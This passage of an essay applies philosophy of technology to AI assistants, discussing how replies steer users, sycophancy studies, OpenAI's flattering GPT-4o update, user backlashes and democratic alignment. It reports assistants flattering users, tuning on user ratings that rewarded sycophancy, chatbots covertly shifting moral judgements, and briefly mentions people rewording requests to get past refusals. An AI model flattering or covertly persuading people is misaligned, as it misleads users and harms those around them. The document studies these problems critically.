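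Verbeek's best example is obstetric ultrasound. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* describes the two routine scans in the Netherlands, one at 10 to 12 weeks and one at 20 weeks. At 11 weeks a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby. The image also shows the fetus without the mother's body around it, which makes it easy to see as a separate person. The scan also presents the fetus as a possible patient, because the practitioner measures the fold of its neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome.

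The parents' position changes too, because they now have to make decisions. Where scanning is normal, even refusing the scan is a choice, and other people may think it irresponsible. A couple who want only to know the due date may still study the practitioner's face for signs of bad news.

Verbeek argues that the scanner can influence parents' decisions about abortion in either direction. Seeing the fetus may strengthen their attachment and discourage abortion, while finding a defect may encourage it. He cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a cleft lip, which is thin evidence for an effect on behaviour. His stronger point is that the scan presents many parents with a decision they would not otherwise face in the same form.

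Designers cannot determine on their own how a technology shapes what its users do and judge. Inventors developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, but its users made it a way to talk over long distances. Revolving doors keep out draughts, as their designers wanted, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek concludes that mediation depends on what designers build in, how users interpret a product, and the technology's unplanned effects.

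### The script of one reply

Suppose a woman suspects that her partner is hiding debts. She asks an assistant to help her get into his email and to tell her whether she is right to be angry. The assistant declines to help with the email and warns that opening someone else's account may be illegal. In a warm, even tone, it tells her that her anger is understandable, then asks whether she would like help planning a conversation with him. Each part of this reply has a script, meaning that it steers what she does or how she judges the situation.

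| Part of the reply | The user it assumes | What is delegated, and by whom | How she can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An intruder who will give up | The company delegates a gatekeeper's duty | Say that they share the account, or use a model without this refusal |
| Warning | Someone who does not know the risk but will heed it | The company delegates the duty of a cautious adviser | Skip it, or ask for answers without warnings |
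| Default tone | Someone who wants polite reassurance | Raters pass on their idea of good manners, perhaps without meaning to | Ask for a blunt answer, or for her partner's side |
| Follow-up question | Someone who will keep talking to the assistant | Possibly nothing; raters may simply have preferred replies that offered more help | Ignore it, or telephone a friend |

The refusal resembles the device that cuts the power. The assistant's designers do not know who is asking, so they do not leave the decision to the user. If the couple really do share the account, she is like the people who could not reach their light switch. People who circulate wordings that get past refusals, or who retrain an open model to remove them, resemble the Polynesian electrician.

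The influence of a chatbot's default tone is harder to notice. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) draws on video game scholar Ian Bogost's idea that rules and procedures can persuade people as speeches do. It argues that RLHF makes a chatbot's usual way of writing an implicit argument about how people ought to write. Because the text seems to have no author, users have little reason to ask whose norms it follows. The paper offers no measurements, but the guessing game in which tuning helped American speakers more than Nigerian ones suggests that developers have a particular user in mind, whether or not they intend to.

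Verbeek's distinction between signs and things limits the comparison with doors. A traffic sign slows drivers through its meaning, while a speed bump slows them physically. The warning in the reply to the woman is a sign. The refusal is closer to a speed bump because she doesn't get the instructions she wanted, whatever she thinks of the rule, though she can try rewording her request. The rest of the reply works through its meaning, as a friend's advice does.

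The ultrasound comparison therefore fits better. The reply draws the woman's attention to some parts of her situation and away from others. By telling her that her anger is understandable, it emphasises her partner's deceit and leaves out the possibility that he is ashamed or that she is mistaken. Unlike a hotel guest with a key, she has also delegated part of the judgement herself by asking whether she is right.

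### Advice, suggestions and dishonest goals

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether an assistant's advice changes people's judgements. The researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave answers on both sides. They then showed 767 Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge such a case. The participants' judgements shifted towards the advice, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said that they would have judged the same way without it.

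In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. They argued for that side more often in their posts and also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. The writers could reject any suggestion, so this is an example of technology influencing people by inviting them to do something, without forcing them.

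*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether such effects last. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. Judgements became stricter or more lenient, as intended, by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift was about 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The control conversations did not change judgements. Participants did not realise that the other chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views about punishment did not change.

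These effects are very large for such a small sample, and they oddly grew after the conversations ended, so a larger trial should repeat the test. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not, so the result shows what a company or government could do if it wanted to.

An assistant can also affect conduct without offering an opinion. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues had people report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. When people reported the results themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, about three quarters were honest.

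The task and the reward were much the same in each case, so the difference comes from how people gave their instructions. People who set a goal such as "profit" can benefit from a lie without putting it into words, while people who write a rule have to spell the lie out. In Verbeek's terms, the goal-setting interface invites cheating and the rule-writing interface inhibits it. An assistant that accepts vague goals is more convenient, but it may also make dishonesty easier.

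### Flattery

Assistants can flatter their users without being instructed to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 widely used models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. The human answers probably reflect American norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison does not show how often an ideal adviser would agree.

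They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The team made the model either flattering or not, and the flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after the flattering reply than after the other one.

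| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The smaller effects on people's own conflicts are more informative, because the participants knew the other person and had a stake in the outcome. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so part of the gap may come from the non-flattering model talking people out of their position. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and some who meant to apologise may not have done so.

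The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or to consider that person's point of view. This is reduction in Verbeek's sense, because the reply obscures the part of the conflict that the user has most trouble seeing. It may explain why people became less willing to make amends, but Cheng and colleagues present this as an exploratory result.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who used these ratings in preference tuning could therefore train an assistant to flatter without intending to, which would be an example of the unplanned effects Verbeek describes.

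### Scripts that users ask for

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead them about the state of the forest, press them into ranking the economy above it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view.

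Transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards, so the study mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential was most common for distorting the user's beliefs, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even a low rate affects many people when an assistant has millions of users.

In some of these conversations, the assistant wrote users a literal script. Users asked what to say to a romantic interest and received complete messages with emojis and instructions on timing, such as to wait three to four hours. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some people later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

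Akrich's theory does not fit this case well, because the users asked for the script. A shy person who knows exactly what they want to say may also be better off with help saying it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not always harmful and that losing a skill is not always disempowering. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a message reflects its sender's values, so users' regrets are better evidence of harm than ratings of disempowerment potential.

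Their feedback data support Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The share of conversations with this potential in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but this does not show that newer models caused the rise, because the people giving feedback may have changed.

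### When the script depends on the user

Latour could describe a door-closer's script by watching one door, because it works the same way for everyone, but an assistant's reply depends on who is asking and how. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study gave different political answers to people who introduced themselves as Democrats and as Republicans, and a flattering assistant tends to take the user's side. If the woman's partner described the same quarrel to the same assistant, it might tell him that his secrecy was understandable.

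An assistant can also respond to a user's objection in its next message, whereas engineers had to design a new seat belt to stop drivers like Latour, who had disconnected his alarm. If the woman says the account is hers, the model may help her, ask for more details or refuse again. She can rewrite the script far more easily than the owners of the lighting kits could, but the assistant also adapts its replies to her.

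Assistants may even shape how users see themselves. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month and then saw what an AI had inferred about their values. Its predictions of their answers to a standard questionnaire were moderately accurate, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some participants liked having an outside view of themselves, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. The study recorded what participants thought of the AI's account but did not test whether it changed their values. It could change them if people trust a description that makes them seem more independent and less traditional than they are.

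An assistant's replies vary, but it can still have a script in the form of a tendency across many conversations. Researchers can measure this tendency, as Cheng and colleagues did by counting endorsements. Akrich could find out about the plugs by visiting people's homes, but nobody could discover a tendency to flatter by reading one conversation, because taking the user's side might be right in any single case. This makes it hard for users to object. Hotel guests all carry the same heavy keys and can complain about them together, while each user of an assistant sees only their own replies.

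### Anticipating influence, and the objection from autonomy

Verbeek thinks designers are responsible for a product's influence on its users as well as for whether it works. At the least, they should check for undesirable influences. They can also build in desirable ones, as the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis had proposed. Achterhuis thought people should tell one another to take shorter showers but also leave part of the job to objects, for example by fitting a water-saving showerhead.

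Nobody can fully predict how people will use a product, so Verbeek suggests two ways to anticipate its influence. The first is for designers to use their imagination. The Dutch collective Eternally Yours, which wanted people to keep their furniture longer, designed a couch with a hidden pattern that appears as the fabric wears. The second is constructive technology assessment, in which designers bring users, pressure groups and companies together during development to try to agree on the design. Verbeek adds that the participants should explicitly discuss how the product will influence people's behaviour, because otherwise this is likely to stay hidden.

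Imagining an assistant's effects is probably not enough, given that OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update soon after its release in 2025 because it was too flattering. A developer could run trials like those of Cheng and colleagues before a release and show the results to people outside the company. The participants should include people who never use the assistant but are affected by its advice, such as the partner in the example. User ratings cannot replace these trials, because people in the experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

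Achterhuis's critics objected that steering people by technical means takes away their freedom and dignity. They argued that if a device makes someone act well, the person has not made a moral choice. They also feared a technocracy in which designers settle moral questions that belong to democratic politics.

Verbeek replies that laws also limit freedom, and few people think the law against murder violates their dignity. Technologies influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so it is better to give that influence a desirable form. A design can also invite people to act in a certain way without forcing them. Verbeek takes the fear of technocracy more seriously, because designers, unlike legislators, do not work democratically. But if nobody discusses a technology's influence, designers will decide it alone, so he wants users and other groups to take part.

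This is a good reply to anyone who wants technology to have no influence at all, but it does not justify any particular kind of steering. The comparison with laws also works better for speed bumps than for chatbots, because drivers can see a speed bump and complain to the council, whereas the people whose moral judgements shifted in the 2026 trial did not know that anyone was trying to shift them.

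In his paper on ultrasound, Verbeek argues that nobody is free of outside influences, and that freedom is the ability to relate to the things that shape us. Expectant parents can reflect on how a scan has changed their experience of pregnancy and decide how to respond. A user who does not know that an assistant tends to take her side cannot reflect on that influence or respond to it, so hidden persuasion and habitual flattery restrict her freedom even under Verbeek's modest definition.

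Telling her about the tendency would help, and so would having the assistant describe how the quarrel might look to her partner. But describing the partner's view by default would also steer her, and the developer would have to defend that choice to users who wanted the assistant to take their side.

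## Can public backlash democratise how models behave?

Users can compare the replies they get from an assistant, and since 2023 users and outsiders have several times pushed a company into changing how a model behaves. Feenberg developed his philosophy of technology with such conflicts in mind. He thinks that people who live with a technology can improve it by standards its makers ignored, and he calls this "democratic rationalization". If he is right, some of these backlashes were a modest form of democratic control, though a sceptic would call them customer complaints.

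### Why efficiency does not settle a design

In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg argues that engineers can usually solve a problem in several workable ways, so efficiency alone "underdetermines" the design, and people with different interests settle the choice. He rejects the view, common among business leaders and officials, that technology advances along a single track towards greater efficiency and that society has to adapt. Early bicycle makers offered a fast machine with a high front wheel, for young men who liked to race, and a slower, safer one with two equal wheels, for people who needed transport. The two shared the market for years, although the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle.

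Once one side wins, people stop seeing its design as a choice. Feenberg calls a social interest built into technical standards in this way a "technical code". His best example is the steamboat boiler. In the early 19th century, American boilers often burst when they were old or when crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, Philadelphia consulted experts on safer designs, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute sent Congress a detailed report. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted. The owners said safer boilers cost too much, and passengers kept buying tickets anyway. Congress passed no effective law until 1852, and by then about 5,000 people had died. The accident rate fell dramatically once the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves.

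Steamboats could run on boilers with thinner or thicker walls. Which kind counted as a proper boiler depended on how much safety passengers were owed, and Congress eventually required more than the market had provided. After that, the thicker wall became part of what people meant by a boiler, so they no longer saw it as an extra safety expense.

Owners often warn that such changes will ruin them. When Parliament debated limits on factory work in 1844, a spokesman for the owners called regulation a "false principle of humanity" that would be fatal to British trade. Parliament limited the working day anyway, children went to school instead, and later machines relied on the skills they learned there. Feenberg concludes that conflicts between efficiency and other values usually disappear once engineers find better designs. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because he picked cases that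 turned out well. But the cases show that an owner's forecast of ruin is based on the present design, which may change.

### What counts as a democratic rationalization

*Agency and Citizenship in a Technological Society*, a lecture by Feenberg (2011), traces the pressure for change to interests that people would not have without a technology. Drivers come to want better roads, and people living beside a freeway come to want cleaner air. Feenberg calls these "participant interests". The same people often notice harms or possibilities that specialists miss, and their place inside the system gives them some power over it. When shoppers learned that tuna fishing was needlessly killing dolphins, they stopped buying the tuna, and the industry eventually changed its nets.

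Users can also change what a technology is for. In the early 1980s the French telephone company gave households a small terminal, the Minitel, for looking things up in databases. Users hacked the network and turned it into a messaging system, which many used to find company and sex. AIDS patients similarly changed medical research. Doctors had restricted access to experimental drugs, partly to protect patients from false hopes. But patients with an incurable illness saw a trial as a form of care, and they could organise quickly because the gay rights movement had already brought many of them together. Their campaign opened up access to the trials.

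Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, lists what such interventions have in common. Together with the result he expects from them, they make a usable test:

- A specific problem turns people whom the designers had overlooked into a public.
- These people describe the problem in a mixture of everyday and technical language.
- They appeal to experts, who respond with a redesign.
- The redesign changes the technical code, so that it takes in a wider range of interests.

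The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how the mixture of languages works. Residents could see and smell that their tap water was foul, and a scientist who tested it found lead. The scientist measured lead as a chemical element, while residents saw it as a threat to their children and a sign of racial discrimination. Sharing the word "lead" allowed each side to act on what the other knew.

Doppelt, in *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, objects that Feenberg has no standard for deciding which demands are democratic. Suppose office workers win more pleasant equipment, and other workers whom nobody consulted lose their jobs as a result. One group has gained power over a technology, but the change is hardly democratic. Doppelt thinks the Minitel's users were customers who found a new use for a product and made it more lucrative. The ramps that disabled people won on American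 pavements are a better example of democratic change, because they gave people the access to public life that other citizens already had.

Feenberg replied to Doppelt that we can judge demands by a historical tradition, shaped by events such as democratic revolutions and the spread of schooling, that values developing human capacities. This standard rules out racist movements but leaves many cases to judgement. He also argued that people's ability to change their circumstances matters in its own right, because modern management denies it to almost everyone. That is a good reason to care who made a change, but it does not show whether the change was good. The test should therefore also include Doppelt's question of whether a change makes people more equal or only satisfies one group.

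### Two early backlashes

In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from engaging in erotic role play. Italy's data protection authority had just warned of risks to children. Users who thought of their Replika as a partner protested, and in March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had signed up before February.

A year later, users found that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse people when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Many of the loudest critics were conservatives, and within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range made no sense. It brought the feature back about six months later. Feenberg's examples mostly come from the left, but his test doesn't exclude these protesters, who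 had found a real fault that the engineers could fix.

### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users, AI experts and former executives soon complained that the updated model flattered people excessively and endorsed delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

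OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

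The weights and release tests are an assistant's closest equivalent to a boiler code. These apparently technical choices determine how much a user's momentary pleasure counts against everything else. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

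Users were therefore on both sides of this dispute. Those who clicked thumbs-up and those who complained online both gave OpenAI feedback, but the people who clicked gave no reasons and had seen only their own conversations. The complainers compared replies and identified a fault. Feenberg's theory explains why the complaints were more useful than the ratings, even though the ratings probably came from many more people. It also suggests that collecting feedback does not make a design process democratic.

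Unlike steamboat passengers, the protesters only had to show that OpenAI had broken its own rule, not persuade it to adopt a new value. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section saying the model should not be sycophantic. OpenAI could also undo the mistake easily because it still had the earlier version.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes to the technical code go beyond restoring a product. But OpenAI wrote the new rules, applies them and can withdraw them, whereas it was a crime for an owner to ignore the boiler code.

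In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that a single default cannot suit 500 million weekly users and that it planned to give them more control. More control helps people who dislike the default, but it leaves a public question to individual users' settings. A user who enjoys flattery can choose it, while the partner or colleague they are quarrelling with still has no say.

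### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT with no transition period, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Many users objected, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that some had treated the old models as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

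Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. He said OpenAI would make GPT-5 warmer, give plenty of notice before any future retirement, and watch usage to decide how long to keep the old model. In ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*, he calls the sudden removal a mistake and says people's attachment to AI models feels stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

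GPT-4o is the hardest case for anyone who wants users to decide how models behave. It was known for its flattering tone, and some of its defenders were in effect asking for the more flattering model. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, which is a reason to distrust such a demand.

Feenberg's cases make the backlash over GPT-4o difficult to dismiss, though. The Minitel's engineers had not planned for people looking for company either, and doctors told AIDS patients that their demands rested on false hopes. In both cases people said that a technical system had left out warmth or care, and Feenberg thinks they were right. The users of GPT-4o made much the same complaint. On his account, they needed a design that met the demand without the harm. He admires innovations of this sort, such as the electric car, which serves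 both commuters and environmentalists. An assistant that is warm without taking the user's side would be another. A warmer GPT-5 was an attempt at this, but it would take an experiment to find out whether users who loved GPT-4o would accept warmth without agreement.

### People who are not customers

In January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images from photographs of women and children. The people in the photographs had no subscriptions they could cancel in protest. xAI at first limited image generation on X to paying users, who could still make such images. After governments threatened to act, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

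The European Union has since amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps, with effect from 2 December 2026. Of all these responses, the ban is the most like the boiler law, because it binds companies that would rather not comply and protects people whether or not they use the product.

In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, which was also a complaint about the April 2025 update. A judgment or settlement could legally oblige OpenAI to keep its promises about testing.

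Feenberg and Doppelt disagree about what prevents such changes. Doppelt thinks it is mainly property rights. A company's engineers act for its owners, and many people accept that owners may design their product as they like, even if they can see that another design would work. He therefore thinks campaigners have to show that the design violates somebody's rights, not just that it was a choice. Feenberg replies that when public health or safety is at stake, companies rarely rely on property rights alone and usually also claim that their freedom serves efficiency.

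The evidence from AI supports Doppelt more than Feenberg. Nobody doubted that OpenAI had the technical means to keep GPT-4o running, and its decision to retire the model rested on its right to choose its own products. The people in the altered photographs got a law because they could appeal to rights that nearly everyone recognises. A legal obligation is not automatically a democratic gain, because governments can also press for changes that favour one side, as the US executive order on political bias did.

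| Backlash | Time to first concession | Lasting standard | Whom the change served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's role play (2023) | Weeks | None | Existing users |
| Gemini's images (2024) | Days | A promise of more testing | People who wanted accurate pictures |
| GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025) | Two days | OpenAI's own release rules | Users and the people around them |
| GPT-4o's removal (August 2025) | A day | A promise of notice | Paying users attached to the old model |
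| Grok's sexualised images (2026) | Days | An EU law | Mainly people who were not customers |

Companies conceded quickly when they could restore an old version or switch something off. Only the backlashes over the flattering update and the sexualised images produced standards that might outlast the news coverage, and only the standard on sexualised images is legally binding.

### Who protests, and whom the company answers

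People who protest online are an unrepresentative sample of users. Ten thousand upvotes is one for every 50,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users that spring. People who have spare time, speak English and have a following are the most likely to be heard, and those whom a model serves worst may stop using it instead of protesting.

Whether critics represent all users matters less for finding a fault than for deciding what to do about it. The residents of Flint did not need a majority of Michigan behind them to be right about the water. Similarly, a few people who post examples of an assistant praising a delusion show that it gives such praise, and OpenAI can then measure how often. But every user has an equal claim to a say in whether an assistant should be warm or reserved, so the loudest should not settle it. Feenberg acknowledges that the public makes mistakes, citing the movement against vaccination,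 and asks that challenges to experts uncover "actual problems capable of solution".

A company may also listen for the wrong reason. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, said that usage would decide its future, and retired it when few people chose it. Doppelt's criticism of the Minitel example applies almost word for word, since this is how a seller treats a product line. Commercial responses can still be good, as the tuna boycott shows, but they give the most weight to people who can take their money elsewhere, and a company has little commercial reason to correct a fault that its customers enjoy.

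### Asking the public first

Companies have also invited people to help write the rules. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written, and put more stress on impartiality. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude.

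In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a similar exercise, in which it asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge how models should answer and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI accepted some changes and rejected others.

A panel like this can be far more representative than a protest, and it can meet before anyone is harmed. But the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Feenberg suspects that formal rights to participate mean little unless they come from people's experience of resisting a particular system. The flattering update partly supports this view. Most people asked in advance would probably say they do not want a sycophantic model, and the Model Spec already included guidance against sycophancy. The problem came from an interaction between reward signals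 that no panel could have foreseen, and people noticed it only by using the updated model.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) go much further. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, they propose aligning the most powerful AI systems with the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, to the extent that these determine what people voluntarily do. People would express this will through deliberation, using software, including AI, that helps very large groups discuss and compare views. The authors start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future, and argue that a powerful system with any aim other than the will of humanity may prevent people from pursuing the future they want.

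Konya and colleagues recognise that someone has to choose a rule for combining everyone's preferences into a decision, but they take no firm position on which rule is right. Preference tuning already uses one such rule, pooling raters' judgements by something like a Borda count. Konya and colleagues also sensibly suggest that a system affecting only some people, such as one run by a local government, should follow the will of those people and not of the whole world.

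### Should the public decide at all?

The alternative is to let people who have thought hard about ethics set the rules. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this the "epistocratic" approach and compare the case for it with the case for letting affected people decide. They point out that neither approach requires a particular technique. Either experts or the public could write the principles for Constitutional AI or supply the judgements for RLHF, so hiring a crowd of raters is not in itself democratic.

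One argument for democracy is that it gives better results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and large groups can make good decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem makes the second point precise. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, a majority of 101 voters picks it about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time.

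The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 almost never. Flattery could have this effect on raters by misleading most of them in the same direction, and collecting more ratings would then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters rarely judge independently, that the theorem could also be used by a group of experts, and that it presupposes a correct answer. People who favour democracy because they think nobody knows the correct answer to moral questions cannot comfortably rely on it.

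The other argument for public participation is about justification rather than results. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can justify imposing a rule on others simply by proving it correct. Letting everyone affected by the rule take part in making it might justify it.

Whether an assistant's rules coerce its users depends on their alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They argue that this does not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. It would be coercive if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Experts could therefore write the rules without coercing anyone, provided people can choose among assistants with different values.

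They raise two further difficulties for the democratic approach. Any procedure needs rules, such as one person, one vote, and someone may reasonably reject those rules. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an assistant, and whoever fills the gaps is imposing values again. The first difficulty affects every democracy, yet most people do not conclude for that reason that elections are illegitimate. The second is more serious for AI, because an assistant has to respond to millions of situations that no vote has covered.

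Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against a monopoly and against assistants that are too similar to one another. Their argument from choice fits the users of GPT-4o, who could cancel and go to a competitor, though not to the same model. It fits the Grok case badly, because a woman whose photograph a stranger alters cannot protect herself by choosing a different chatbot. Nor can someone whose partner has been told by a flattering assistant that they are to blame. The case for a public decision is strongest for rules that protect people like them. For an assistant's tone with its own user, a choice of products may be enough, as long as the user can tell how the tone affects them.

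## Is it a mistake to treat value conflicts as alignment problems?

Steingrüber and Baum ask who should write an assistant's rules, a question that makes sense only when people disagree about the rules. If a model does something nobody wants, engineers have to repair it, and a vote would not help. Several critics think alignment research confuses these two situations and offers technical methods for both.

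### From the technological fix to the solutionism trap

Alvin Weinberg, who for many years directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research, championed the idea that engineering could solve social problems. In 1965 he coined the term "technological fix" for engineering that gets around problems people usually regard as social, political or cultural (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*).

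Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, pointed to reactors, nuclear bombs and space radar as proof that large-scale, organised research could solve the hardest technological problems. He therefore looked for ways to turn social problems into technological ones, so that people would not have to change their attitudes first. He counted the hydrogen bomb, for example, as a fix for war. But Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, quotes him calling such fixes "at best temporary expedients" that create new problems as they solve old ones.

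Weinberg saw an advantage in restating a social problem in technical terms. Morozov calls much the same habit "solutionism" and considers it a mistake.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied this criticism to machine learning. It described five "traps" that researchers working on algorithmic fairness fall into when they study a program's inputs and outputs but leave out the society around it. Two of these traps bear directly on alignment.

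The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. For example, some American courts use a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, to help the judge decide whether to release that person before trial. A team that starts from the program can keep improving its predictions without asking whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues want the team to find out first whether missing a hearing is mostly a sign of being poor. If it is, paying for defendants' transport might do more good than a better prediction.

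The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, which no mathematical definition can capture. One example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true at the same time.

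| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend but rated high risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Suppose a court uses a program to rate people's risk of reoffending. A high rating is correct 80% of the time in both group A and group B, and the program identifies 80% of future offenders in both. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high rating. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three figures. These definitions of fairness therefore conflict, and mathematics can't settle which one a court should use.

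Selbst and colleagues add that fairness can depend on how someone reached a decision. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. People also keep arguing about what fairness requires, and Selbst and colleagues think that writing one answer into code without a transparent process violates democratic ideals.

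### The criticism applied to alignment

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* calling for researchers to study an AI system's risks together with the institutions and people around it. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarises it as an argument against a narrowly technical approach. According to Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the editorial warned that when advanced digital technologies are unrestrained, people use them to gain money and influence, harming democracy, justice and human rights. On this view, work on AI safety should include reducing those harms.

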